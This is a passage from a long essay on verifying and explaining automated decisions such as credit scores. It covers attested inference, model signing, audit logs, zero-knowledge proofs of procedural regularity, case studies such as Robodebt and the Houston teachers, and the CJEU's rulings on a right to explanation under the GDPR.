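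The applicant also couldn't judge the rubric, because the manifest contains only its hash. Bicakci cites a study in which language models' scores for grant proposals partly agreed with experts' scores, but also varied systematically with a proposal's length, framing and institution. An agency whose model had these biases could still attest every score. The written justifications discuss the particular application, so they are more useful to the applicant than any hash. But the signature shows only that the model wrote them, and they may not describe what produced the scores. The bundle also leaves out the panel's decision, so if the panel rejected an applicant with high scores from the model, the applicant couldn't learn why from the bundle.

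The agency also has a conflict of interest if it maintains the manifest, because it decides what counts as the correct configuration and could approve a worse rubric by publishing a new hash. The public log would show that something had changed but not what. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to hold the manifest. The rubric is also hard to keep secret if applicants receive their bundles. Each bundle reveals scores on the individual criteria, so a university that collected hundreds could work out much of what the model rewards.

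When the proposal appeared in April 2026, Bicakci considered zero-knowledge proofs too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters. That reason for choosing hardware is weaker now that Solberg's system handles a model of that size. But the system's proofs don't yet hide the weights, which this agency needs to keep hidden.

An agency might have trouble buying what it needs. *Beyond Training* checked the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon in May 2026 and found that none offered attested inference through its main interface for language models or issued a certificate for each output. Google and Amazon do sell secure machines on which customers could build attested inference. The survey left out Microsoft's Azure, which, according to Bicakci, runs a language model in a secure environment and publishes a list of approved versions of the model, the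 software and the hidden instructions.

### Signed models, datasets and images

An attestation can show that the server loaded the approved scorecard, but not where the scorecard came from. Model signing provides part of this information. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format. The publisher hashes every file in the model, such as the weights and settings, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm who signed the model and that the files haven't changed since. NVIDIA uses this format to sign all the models it hosts in its own catalogue.

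CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition for AI security, extends the idea to other statements about a model. A producer could sign a claim about how it trained the model and on what data, or about the model's score on a test. Each claim has the form "as attested by identity A". The signature proves that A made the claim, and the recipient decides whether to believe A. If the claim turns out to be false, the recipient can stop trusting A. CoSAI advises producers to sign early, because an insider could alter a model between training and publication, and a later signature would cover the altered version.

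The same paper states that signing guarantees neither performance nor fairness, yet it also calls model signing "a key element for AI explainability". The second claim is true only in a limited sense. A lender that discovers its scorecard treats some group badly can use signed records to trace the problem to the dataset responsible, but a refused applicant can't learn from those records which facts in the file lowered the score most.

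Data can carry signed records as well. The open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) attaches a signed manifest to a file, recording who made it, how, when and from which earlier files. Cameras from several makers add these manifests automatically, and image generators such as Adobe Firefly use them to label their output as synthetic. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the method to training datasets, models and their output.

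*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes the weak points of such labels. Cropping or resizing a photo breaks the match with the camera's signature. Editing software can sign the new version, but then everyone has to trust that software. Invisible watermarks and image fingerprints can help reconnect an altered picture with its record. None of these methods shows that the content is true. If a loan applicant photographs a forged payslip, the camera will still correctly sign the time and place of the photograph.

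Records of where training data came from tend to break off as the data passes between the people who prepare it. A developer can sign the original files and can prove, with extra computation, that it trained a model on a particular final dataset. In between, people select, correct and convert the data, and Balan and colleagues found that existing systems don't make this stage fully verifiable. In 2025 they knew of no working system that linked every stage from the raw data to an output. Sharif (2026) proposed such a system to the Internet Engineering Task Force in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, an individual draft with an expiry date of 2 October 2026.

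### Event logs and Article 12

Signed files describe things that exist before a decision. To find out what happened on the day of the refusal, an auditor needs a log, a record of events that the software writes as it works. An entry in the lender's log might contain the time, the version of the scorecard, a hash of the applicant's file and the score.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include software that evaluates people's creditworthiness, unless its purpose is to detect fraud. The logs must make a system's operation traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. They must help identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the organisation using it monitor its operation. Other articles require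 providers and users to keep the logs, generally for at least six months. Banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires.

Article 12 leaves the contents of a credit log fairly open, since it prescribes a minimum list of entries only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. It doesn't require hashes or signatures, so a lender could meet its wording with a log that its own administrators can edit. A lender that wants to convince outsiders can put the entries into a Merkle tree and publish the root at regular intervals, so that any later deletion or change would show. Even then, an event that nobody logged leaves no trace. Commercial services in which a language model looks up documents before it answers have a similar weakness. *Beyond Training* found that all four of its vendors can link an answer to its sources, but the model writes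 these citations, and the vendors don't protect the records against tampering.

Article 12 requires traceability, mainly for the benefit of providers, users and supervisors. It gives the applicant no right to read the log. Article 86 of the Act deals separately with explanations to affected people.

Suppose the lender went far beyond what the law requires and kept a complete chain of records. The records would show which creditor reported the missed payment and when, which loans were in the training data, which committee members approved the scorecard, what software was on the server, and the minute in which the applicant got 532 points. If the missed payment was a stranger's, the applicant could trace the mistake to the creditor who made it. The records would also show who approved the 40-point deduction, but they would include a reason for it only if somebody had written one down, and that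 reason might be a bad one.

### The model and the system around it

A chain of records about the model can be complete and still miss what shaped an answer. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, argues that auditors often confuse a language model with the deployed system, which is everything between the user's question and the reply. A provider may put hidden instructions before the question or add documents that the user never sees. It may also shift the numbers inside the model as it runs, or adjust the scores of possible next tokens before the system picks one. The weights, and therefore their hash, stay the same. Song adds shortcuts, such as cutting off part of a long text before the model reads it or reusing an answer to a similar earlier question.

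Camargo also proves that outputs alone can't show which of these layers caused a bias. Suppose a language model reads loan files, and for one particular file it answers "approve" with probability 0.6 and "refuse" with probability 0.4. Somebody wants 0.3 and 0.7 instead. Adding an amount to a word's score multiplies its probability by the exponential of that amount (before the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1). So the provider can use this rule, where P is the model's probability for a word and Q is the desired one:

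new score = old score + log(Q/P)

For "approve" the rule adds log(0.3/0.6), about −0.69, which halves the probability to 0.3. For "refuse" it adds log(0.7/0.4), about 0.56, which multiplies the probability by 1.75, to 0.7. The rule works for any desired probabilities, as long as it doesn't have to produce a word to which the model assigns zero probability.

A second provider could have a model that gives 0.3 and 0.7 because of its training, without any steering. Both systems would refuse this file 70 percent of the time. If they also match on every other file, an auditor can't tell them apart with any number of test questions. This assumes that a model with exactly these probabilities exists, and a real one would only come close. The small difference would hardly help an auditor, who sees a limited number of answers and so can't measure the probabilities exactly.

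The remedy depends on the cause. If an audit finds that the system refuses people from one district too often, the lender might have to retrain the model or only delete a line from the hidden instructions. An auditor who can also run an untouched reference copy of the model may find that the deployed system behaves differently, but can't tell from that difference alone whether instructions, added documents or steering caused it. Camargo presents all this as technically possible and offers no evidence that major providers secretly steer their models for political or commercial ends.

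Attestation can narrow the possible causes of a decision. Camargo suggests a signed statement containing the time and separate hashes of the weights, the steering policy, the settings for choosing tokens and the serving software. This list leaves out the hidden instructions and the added documents, and the provider can change any unmeasured layer without affecting the signature. A longer list later in the paper includes both, and Song's design includes the instructions. Because the same model can behave differently a month later, a signed log of changes would also let an auditor establish which policy was in force on the day of a refusal. To find the cause of a bias, the auditor would then have to open the hashed files and, for example, run the model with the steering switched off.

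Attestation cannot show that a policy is fair. The chip hashes a discriminatory instruction the same way as a harmless one, and both will match the reference list if the lender has approved them. Suppose the hidden instructions tell the model to treat a gap in employment as a warning sign. Attestation can establish that the system contained this instruction when it processed the applicant's file. To judge the instruction, somebody has to read it, find out how often it counts against parents who stayed at home with a child, and decide whether the law allows that.

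## Proving that everyone was judged by the same rule

An applicant with good evidence that the approved scorecard produced their score of 532 still can't tell how the lender treated everybody else. The lender might keep a more lenient scorecard for its directors' relatives, or it might have written the current one last week with particular applicants in mind. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll and colleagues showed how to rule out such practices. They were arguing against a common view among legal scholars that organisations should publish their source code, the program as its programmers wrote it.

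### Why publishing the code falls short

Source code is hard to read, even for experts. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw that endangered most internet users and went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could inspect. If a lender trained its model on past cases, the code shows how the training worked but not the resulting weights. A program's behavior may also depend on other software on the same computer, or even the time of day.

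Even a reader who understood the code perfectly couldn't be sure that the lender had used it. Ordinary logs wouldn't prove it, because administrators can edit them. Testing the program on invented applicants wouldn't be enough either, because testers can cover only a tiny share of the possible applications and would almost certainly miss a line that adds 100 points for one particular person.

Kroll and colleagues think disclosing the rule is often unnecessary, because a zero-knowledge proof can show that the lender applied the same rule to everyone. They also think disclosure can do harm. If a tax authority published the signs that lead it to audit someone, tax cheats would avoid showing those signs.

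### Four conditions

American constitutional law has long required general rules rather than rules made for one person, and Kroll and colleagues cite a Supreme Court decision of 1894 to that effect. For software, they turn this idea of procedural regularity into four conditions:

- The decision-maker used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed and recorded the whole rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
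- Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controlled any random choice.

The lender can meet the first three by publishing the commitment to its scorecard somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper, and attaching a proof to each decision. If the scorecard's commitment is the same string in every proof, the lender used one rule throughout. A more lenient scorecard for relatives would need a second commitment, which anybody could see.

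Commitments alone would leave a loophole. The lender could commit to gibberish, or later say that it had lost the secret value needed to open the commitment. A court could then assume the worst, as American courts may when someone destroys evidence, but it still wouldn't know what the rule had been. The proof closes the loophole because the lender has to show, at the time of each decision, that it committed to a working rule.

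Two gaps remain when a lender uses this method. First, fixing the rule in advance protects strangers better than people the lender already knows. Kroll and colleagues point out that a postcode, gender and birth month together can single out one person. A lender could commit to a rule that deducts 50 points for such a combination and apply it to every customer, and every proof would be valid. To rule this out, the lender would have to show the rule to an overseer or prove something more about it, such as that it uses only the inputs on a published list. Second, the proofs cover only the decisions that the lender submits. If a branch manager approves a neighbour's loan by hand and files nothing, somebody has to notice that the lender has made more loans than it has proofs for.

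### Random choices that nobody can steer

Some decisions involve chance, either to keep people from gaming the system, as in tax audits, or to share out something scarce. Chance is easy to abuse because any result could have happened honestly. Suppose an official wants a friend to land in the top 1 percent of a randomly ordered list. Each run of the program has a 1 in 100 chance of putting the friend there, so 459 runs give the official a 99 percent chance of getting at least one suitable list. A computer can do that in moments, and the published list looks as random as any other.

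Kroll and colleagues propose that the program compute all its random values from one recorded seed, so that an overseer can replay the draw. No one should be able to control the seed, which is hard to ensure because people can weight dice and chill lottery ping-pong balls. One employee of an American lottery association installed software on the computer that drew the numbers and used it to buy winning tickets. The safest method is to mix numbers from several parties that don't trust each other. The decision-maker also has to fix the order of the cases beforehand, because otherwise it could look at the upcoming random values and choose who gets each one.

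### The visa lottery, step by step

The Diversity Visa Lottery shows how these pieces work together. As Kroll and colleagues describe it, the US State Department used the lottery each year to give 50,000 immigrants permanent residence, favouring people from countries that had sent few immigrants. The department sorted applicants into six regions and randomly ordered the applicants in each. A formula in the law set the number of places for each region, and the people at the top of each list won if they then passed the screening.

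Some applicants suspected favouritism. Winners faced a more serious risk, because people at home might see the visa as a reward for secretly helping the United States and punish them for it. The State Department had also first announced incorrect results for the 2012 lottery because of programming errors and lax management. Publishing the software would not have helped much, because it took its random numbers from the computer's operating system and would have produced a different list on every run. Publishing the applications would have exposed people who wanted to keep their application secret. Replacing names with record numbers would not have worked either, because officials could have assigned the winning numbers to their favourites afterwards.

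Long before anyone applies to the redesigned lottery, the department publishes a commitment to its source code in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and fixes a random number of its own. When applications close, it publishes a commitment to all the data in them. It then holds a public ceremony to draw a second random number. The software combines both numbers with a hash of each application to decide that applicant's place in the list. The department can't choose its own number to favor particular applicants because it doesn't yet know who they are. It also can't gain anything by rearranging the applications, since each place depends on what the application contains. Applicants could contribute randomness too, for example by entering a short number on the form.

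With the results, the department publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, run on the committed applications and random numbers, gives the announced list. Any entrant with the right software can check this proof and confirm that the commitment to the code is the one published months earlier. If the department also gives entrants the means to open the commitments to their own data, they can check that nobody altered or dropped their application, without learning anything about the other entrants. People who never applied can check the proof too, which gives a winner some defence against the charge of collaboration.

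In a dispute, a court or auditing agency can demand the code, the applications and the random values, compare them with the commitments, and run the draw again. The overseer also has to read the code to see whether it follows the law, because this kind of proof doesn't show that. A programming error like the one in 2012 could pass every check an entrant can make, since the department would have committed to the faulty software.

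Kroll and colleagues acknowledge another weakness. Officials could add invented applicants to the pool and, if one of them won, give the place to anyone they liked. Proving that the pool contains only real people is technically difficult, and they point to research on secure electronic voting for this problem.

They write that after these steps an entrant can be sure the decision is "fully explainable", meaning that the department could reproduce it and account for it. For a lottery, that is nearly as good as a substantive explanation, because an unsuccessful entrant lost by chance and there is little else to explain. The rule is also public, since it is set by statute. A refused borrower, by contrast, faces a secret rule that somebody chose, and has good reason to ask what it is and whether it is fair.

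### What a consistent rule leaves to reviewers

Kroll and colleagues concede that a consistent rule can still be a bad one, and they call justifying the rule "a separate challenge". They put consistency first because nobody can usefully examine a rule for fairness without knowing that it was used to make the decisions. Suppose a rejected applicant sues for discrimination. A lender that had deducted points from women could give the court a harmless scorecard and claim to have used it all along. If the lender had committed to its scorecard before the dispute, the court could open the commitment and consider arguments about the actual scorecard.

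The same cryptography can prove some facts about the rule itself. Software could compute every credit score twice, the second time with the applicant's gender reversed, and prove that both scores are equal. But a lender can ignore gender and still disadvantage women by using something correlated with it. The article's example is employers who consider how long people stay in a job, which is shorter on average for women because some leave to have children. Kroll and colleagues add that banning such attributes altogether can be a mistake, since using them sometimes makes the results fairer.

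Kroll and colleagues leave it to lawmakers and courts to say what counts as discrimination, and want investigations of fairness to stay open to review after the fact. Legislators often leave laws vague because they can't agree on the details or can't foresee every case. A programmer who has to turn such a law into code must fill in the details, usually without legal expertise and without answering to voters. Kroll and colleagues advise computer scientists to build systems that others can review later, and lawmakers to state more precisely which properties the software must have.

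There is also a legal reason to check a rule for discrimination before using it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion test for firefighters because minority candidates passed only about half as often as white ones. The Supreme Court ruled that an employer needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable before it discards results for this reason, but that it may design a test to be fair beforehand. Kroll and colleagues infer that an agency that corrected an algorithm's results afterwards could face the same objection.

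### Secret software in court

*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, 2022) extends the argument to other areas of law. It deals with people who must either reveal far more than the point at issue or prove nothing. For example, a 2013 government report criticised the American tax authority for using words such as "tea party" in organisations' names to select them for closer review. If the authority published its selection rules, cheats could get around them, but if it kept them secret, people would suspect political bias. Bamberger and colleagues suggest that a review board publish a test for selection software. The authority would then attach to each audit a proof that it had made the selection with software that passed the test.

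Their most detailed example is a program that New York City's medical examiner developed to analyse mixtures of DNA from crime scenes. A state commission approved it, and the examiner began using it in criminal cases in 2011 but refused to show defence lawyers the code. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the code disclosed under a protective order. A defence expert found a function that discarded some data without notifying the user, and argued that someone must have added it after the tests behind the program's approval. The finding cast doubt on possibly thousands of cases.

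Bamberger and colleagues describe how a proof could work for a similar program that was kept secret for a good reason. The regulator digitally signs a document containing the approved algorithm. When prosecutors present a result, they also prove that the regulator signed an algorithm that gives this result when run on the DNA data. The defendant and the court can check the proof without seeing the algorithm. Bitan, Canetti and colleagues (2022), in *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights*, built a proof of concept for hidden software that police use in investigations.

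The regulator would have to decide in advance how detailed a document to sign. If the document covers every line of code, fixing a trivial bug requires a new approval. If it describes the method only loosely, a function that discards data may fit the description. In New York, employees of the medical examiner apparently made this decision themselves. Bamberger and colleagues see an advantage in a proof forcing the regulator to make the decision openly.

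But a proof might have kept the New York problem hidden. If the function was added late and the approved document was detailed enough, the prosecutors could not have produced a valid proof, and the change would have been exposed. If the function was already there when the commission approved the program, every proof would have been valid, and the defence expert would never have read the code and found the function. Bamberger and colleagues recognise that limited disclosure prevents chance discoveries. They also warn that fixing a rule so firmly in advance makes early mistakes harder to correct. They see no legitimate reason for keeping the New York program secret, so they consider disclosure the right remedy in that case.

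### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how little consistency helps when the rule is unlawful. From 2015 the government used tax records to look for people it had overpaid in welfare. The law based these payments on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records gave one figure for a longer period, so the scheme divided that figure evenly across the fortnights. According to the official inquiry, as reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, officials had earlier used such averages in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement. Under Robodebt the average applied automatically unless the person supplied other information and the department accepted it.

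In an invented example, a benefit pays 600 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100. A casual worker stays with one employer all year and earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights. The shifts then stop, and the worker truthfully reports no income and draws the full benefit for the remaining 13. The employer reports 13,000 dollars for the year, which averages 500 dollars a fortnight. At that income the benefit would be 400 dollars, so the computer calculates an overpayment of 200 dollars for each of the last 13 fortnights and issues a bill for 2,600 dollars, although the worker owes nothing.

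The arithmetic is correct, and the government could have committed to the formula in 2015 and attached a valid proof to every demand. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) compared the formula with people's actual circumstances and with the law, and found that averaging, as the government used it, was neither accurate nor compliant with the Social Security Act 1991. A legal expert quoted in Law Society Journal's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* explains that an annual figure can't establish what somebody earned in a given past fortnight. The error especially affected some groups, such as students. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that their earnings are rarely spread evenly over a tax year, which doesn't match the academic year.

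The law required the government to establish how much each person earned in each fortnight, which it could not have proved because it didn't have the data. Trying to write that requirement down as a specification would have made the gap obvious before the first demand went out. Even without a specification, the officials in charge had plenty of warnings. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases while the scheme carried on. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the government unlawfully claimed 1.73 billion Australian dollars from more than 400,000 people by November 2019.

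The scheme ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The inquiry referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026), which has since reported on its investigation. Proofs of procedural regularity could have exposed an official who spared a friend or changed the formula after a complaint. They would not have revealed any problem with averaging, because the scheme applied it to everyone it was meant for.

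### The Houston teachers

From 2011 to 2015, the school district in Houston, Texas, rated many of its teachers partly by a statistical model from SAS, a software company. The model's rule was secret, and nobody outside SAS could tell whether the software had followed it. The model compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the difference is. If a teacher's students fell 3 points short of average progress and the standard error was 1.25, the index was −2.4, and anything under −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. A small mistake could change a teacher's category. If correct data had put the shortfall at 2.4 points, the index would have been −1.92, one category higher.

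The Houston Independent School District wanted to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Nine teachers and their union sued. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that low scores realistically threatened teachers' jobs. SAS treated the software that produced the scores as a trade secret and showed it to neither the teachers nor the district. The district admitted that it didn't check the scores and that a teacher who tried to reproduce one was bound to fail. The teachers' expert, who had seen much more of the code than any teacher could, also failed.

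Earlier decisions entitle a teacher facing dismissal to learn the reasons in enough detail to show any error in them. The court held that the evidence "amply supports" the teachers' claim that secret scores did not meet this standard, and it refused to dismiss the claim. It treated the teachers' inability to check their scores as a possible violation of due process in itself, so it did not need to find that any particular score was wrong. The ruling was not a final judgment, and the court sided with the district on some of the teachers' other claims.

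In a footnote to its opinion, the court distinguishes whether a score is accurate from whether it measures good teaching, which the court considered separately. It calls a score accurate if properly tested software followed SAS's own method on the right data. Education Week (2017) reports that teachers of pupils who were still learning English risked lower scores, which is one reason to doubt that the scores measure good teaching.

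SAS could in principle have used the method of Kroll and colleagues. It would have committed to its software and the statewide test results, then given each teacher a proof that their score had been computed from them. Teachers could then have known that SAS had used the same method and results for all of them. If SAS had also shown them the data for their own classes, they could have looked for a pupil they had never taught or a mistyped result. They still could not have checked other schools' data for errors, so a court might have wanted more.

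The district and the union settled in October 2017. By then the district had stopped using the scores and, according to the American Federation of Teachers, the national union, had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. Even with a valid proof, a teacher with an index of −2.4 would not have known why their class made less progress than others, or what to do differently. But a teacher who found another class's results in the data could have contested the dismissal without understanding the model.

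## What European law requires a person to be told

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, has rules about automated decisions and what people can learn about them. A borrower in the European Union can rely on these rules rather than argue from general principles of fair procedure, as the Houston teachers did. The duties fall on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process a person's data. For a refused loan, this is the lender and sometimes also a credit bureau.

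### What the GDPR provides

Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h) of the GDPR use nearly the same wording to require a controller that makes automated decisions to tell the person that it does so. The controller must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and expected consequences for the person. The three provisions apply at different times, and Article 22 determines which decisions they cover.

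| Provision | When it applies | What the controller has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 13(2)(f) | It collects data from the person, for example on a loan application form | Give the information at that moment, without waiting for a request |
| Article 14(2)(g) | It gets the data from someone else, for example a credit bureau | Give the information without a request, usually within a month |
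| Article 15(1)(h) | The person asks, before or after a decision | Give the information in reply, usually within a month |
| Article 22 | It makes a decision by computer alone that seriously affects the person | Have one of three legal grounds and provide safeguards |

In a case about SCHUFA, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023), held that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them to a similar degree. The invented lender's refusal meets all three if its software turns down every applicant below 570 without anyone looking at the file.

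The wording gives people a right not to face such decisions, but the CJEU treats it as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes the right. The ban does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person state their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

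If an employee genuinely weighed each application, Article 22 wouldn't apply, and the GDPR might not require the lender to explain its logic. The information provisions require this explanation "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers, which leaves open whether they ever require it in other cases.

Recital 71 repeats the safeguards and adds a right to "an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the reasons for it. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital creates no duty by itself. Article 22 does not mention an explanation, and lawyers argued for years about what that omission meant.

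The phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" was little help, because the invented lender could comply with some reading of it in very different ways:

- It could state that it scores applicants on income, debts and payment history.
- It could send the whole formula, with the weights.
- It could tell this applicant that the missed payment cost 40 points and made the difference.
- It could supply everything needed to recompute the 532 and check that the lender really used the formula.

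### The dispute over a right to explanation

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the argument in 2016 with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They read Article 22 together with the information duties and concluded that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. They held that an adequate explanation must at least show how the inputs relate to the prediction, so that people could find out which features matter most, or whether a model is less likely to recommend a loan for members of a minority. They were mainly interested in what this would require of machine learning, and their legal argument was brief.

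In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR requires an account of how a system works in general, but not an account of a particular decision.

Wachter and colleagues based their case on the text. Article 22(3) lists the safeguards, and an explanation isn't among them. The European Parliament had wanted to include one in the article itself, but the final version mentions it only in the recital, so they took the omission to be deliberate. Articles 13 and 14 can't require reasons for a particular refusal, because the duty arises when the controller obtains the data, before any decision. Article 15 uses the same words, including "envisaged consequences", which refers to the future, so they inferred that it requires the same general information even when the request comes after the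 decision. They also pointed to the protection of trade secrets. In 2014, under the older data protection law, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had allowed SCHUFA to keep its scoring formula secret.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is a right to an explanation, whatever one calls it. The information has to mean something to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training, and should at least let that person exercise their other rights. They also doubted that one can separate the system from the decision. Someone who fully understands the invented scorecard and knows that the file contains 28, 42 and 1 can work out the score of 532 and see what lowered it.

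The last point is convincing for a scorecard but less so for a neural network, whose weights are much harder to read. The drafting history that Wachter and colleagues rely on suggests that lawmakers chose not to require an explanation in Article 22(3), but it can't establish what "meaningful" requires in Article 15.

### When a score is itself a decision

The CJEU had to decide who owes an explanation before it could consider what one must contain. A German woman, called OQ in the judgment, was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered false. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but treated the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

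OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in the law if only the lender counted as making a decision. SCHUFA would then have no duty to explain its logic, and the lender might have such a duty but couldn't fulfil it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

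The CJEU closed the gap on 7 December 2023 by treating the score itself as the decision. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated. It also affected consumers, since the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse their loan applications in almost all cases. A credit bureau therefore makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a third party "draws strongly". It needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 and must give the person meaningful information about the logic involved.

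This conclusion depends on a finding of fact about how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A bureau whose clients give the score only a minor role could argue that the ruling doesn't apply to it. The judgment also concerns a score that one company passes to another, so it doesn't directly settle the case of a bank that computes its own score and has an employee approve the result. The same reasoning would suggest checking whether the employee ever departs from the score.

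The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether SCHUFA had a valid exception to the ban. The only candidate was a provision of German law on scoring, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this provision was compatible with the GDPR. If it wasn't, SCHUFA's scoring would have breached the ban even if SCHUFA had explained the scores well.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) then dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as unable to afford it. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to say more than it already had.

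Dun & Bradstreet had told CK little more than that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. The score it sent her indicated that her credit standing was very good, which didn't fit with a refusal over 10 euros. In October 2019 a federal court found that the company had breached Article 15(1)(h), or had at least failed to justify not telling her more. The company provided nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

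CK challenged this before Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to list what the company would have to disclose. The expert wanted CK to receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also asked for other people's results under the same rule. According to Richard de la Tour's (2024) opinion advising the CJEU in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the list was to contain at least 25 comparable profiles from the same period, without anonymisation. CK could then have checked whether the formula produced those people's scores too, but the disclosure would have compromised their privacy.

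The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required. The CJEU began with the wording of Article 15, which varies between the EU's languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions call for useful information, the Romanian for relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish for important information. The English "meaningful" and the German "aussagekräftig" can refer to both how intelligible and how valuable the information is. The CJEU decided that these senses complement one another. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words meaning "procedure" and "principles", and the CJEU drew on them to hold that a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result.

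The purpose of Article 15(1)(h) supported this reading, because people have to understand the reasons for a decision before they can sensibly comment on it or contest it, as Article 22 entitles them to do. The CJEU concluded that Article 15(1)(h) contains "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result. It used Recital 71, which mentions an explanation, to interpret this binding article, without treating the recital itself as binding.

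The judgment recognises the right to an explanation that Goodman and Flaxman predicted, though its reasoning is much closer to that of Selbst and Powles. A purely general description given in advance is no longer enough once somebody asks about their own case. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, also reads the judgment as establishing a real right to an explanation. Some of what Wachter and colleagues argued still holds. The right covers only decisions that fall under Article 22 and doesn't extend to the full algorithm, and trade secrets can limit it.

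### Neither the formula nor every step

Under paragraph 59 of the judgment, a controller can't comply just by sending "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse the controller from explaining it, so a lender that uses a neural network has the same duty as one that uses a scorecard.

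The invented lender could argue that its formula isn't complex, and some applicants could use it. But the lender would be unwise to send the formula alone, because the GDPR requires clear and plain language. A record of every step, down to the binary digits of 37, would help most people even less.

In paragraph 62, the CJEU suggests an approach that might work, which is to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The Vienna court may find this sufficient. Such statements are called counterfactuals. An example is that the refused applicant would have got the loan without the missed payment. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed such explanations with Chris Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, when they believed that the GDPR didn't require any explanation of individual decisions.

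A true counterfactual can still leave out too much. The lender could write that an income of 47,000 euros would have been enough, but not mention the missed payment. Paragraph 61 of the judgment should prevent this, because it requires the person to understand which of their data the controller used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release, adds that the person should understand how the controller used them. The press release isn't binding, but an account of procedure and principles could hardly omit this. A sensible letter would name income, the debt ratio and the missed payment, explain the effect of each, and then give the counterfactual.

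Even a letter like that would explain the 40-point deduction without justifying it. Other parts of the GDPR impose some conditions on the rule behind the deduction. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must provide for appropriate statistical methods and for measures against errors and discrimination. An applicant who understands the deduction can better argue that it breaches such conditions.

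The CJEU also distinguished explaining a decision from checking whether the data behind it are correct. If the missed payment belongs to a stranger with the same name, the applicant can discover this through the general right of access in Article 15, which covers the data themselves, and then have the entry corrected. The explanation helps by showing the applicant which entry to check.

### Trade secrets

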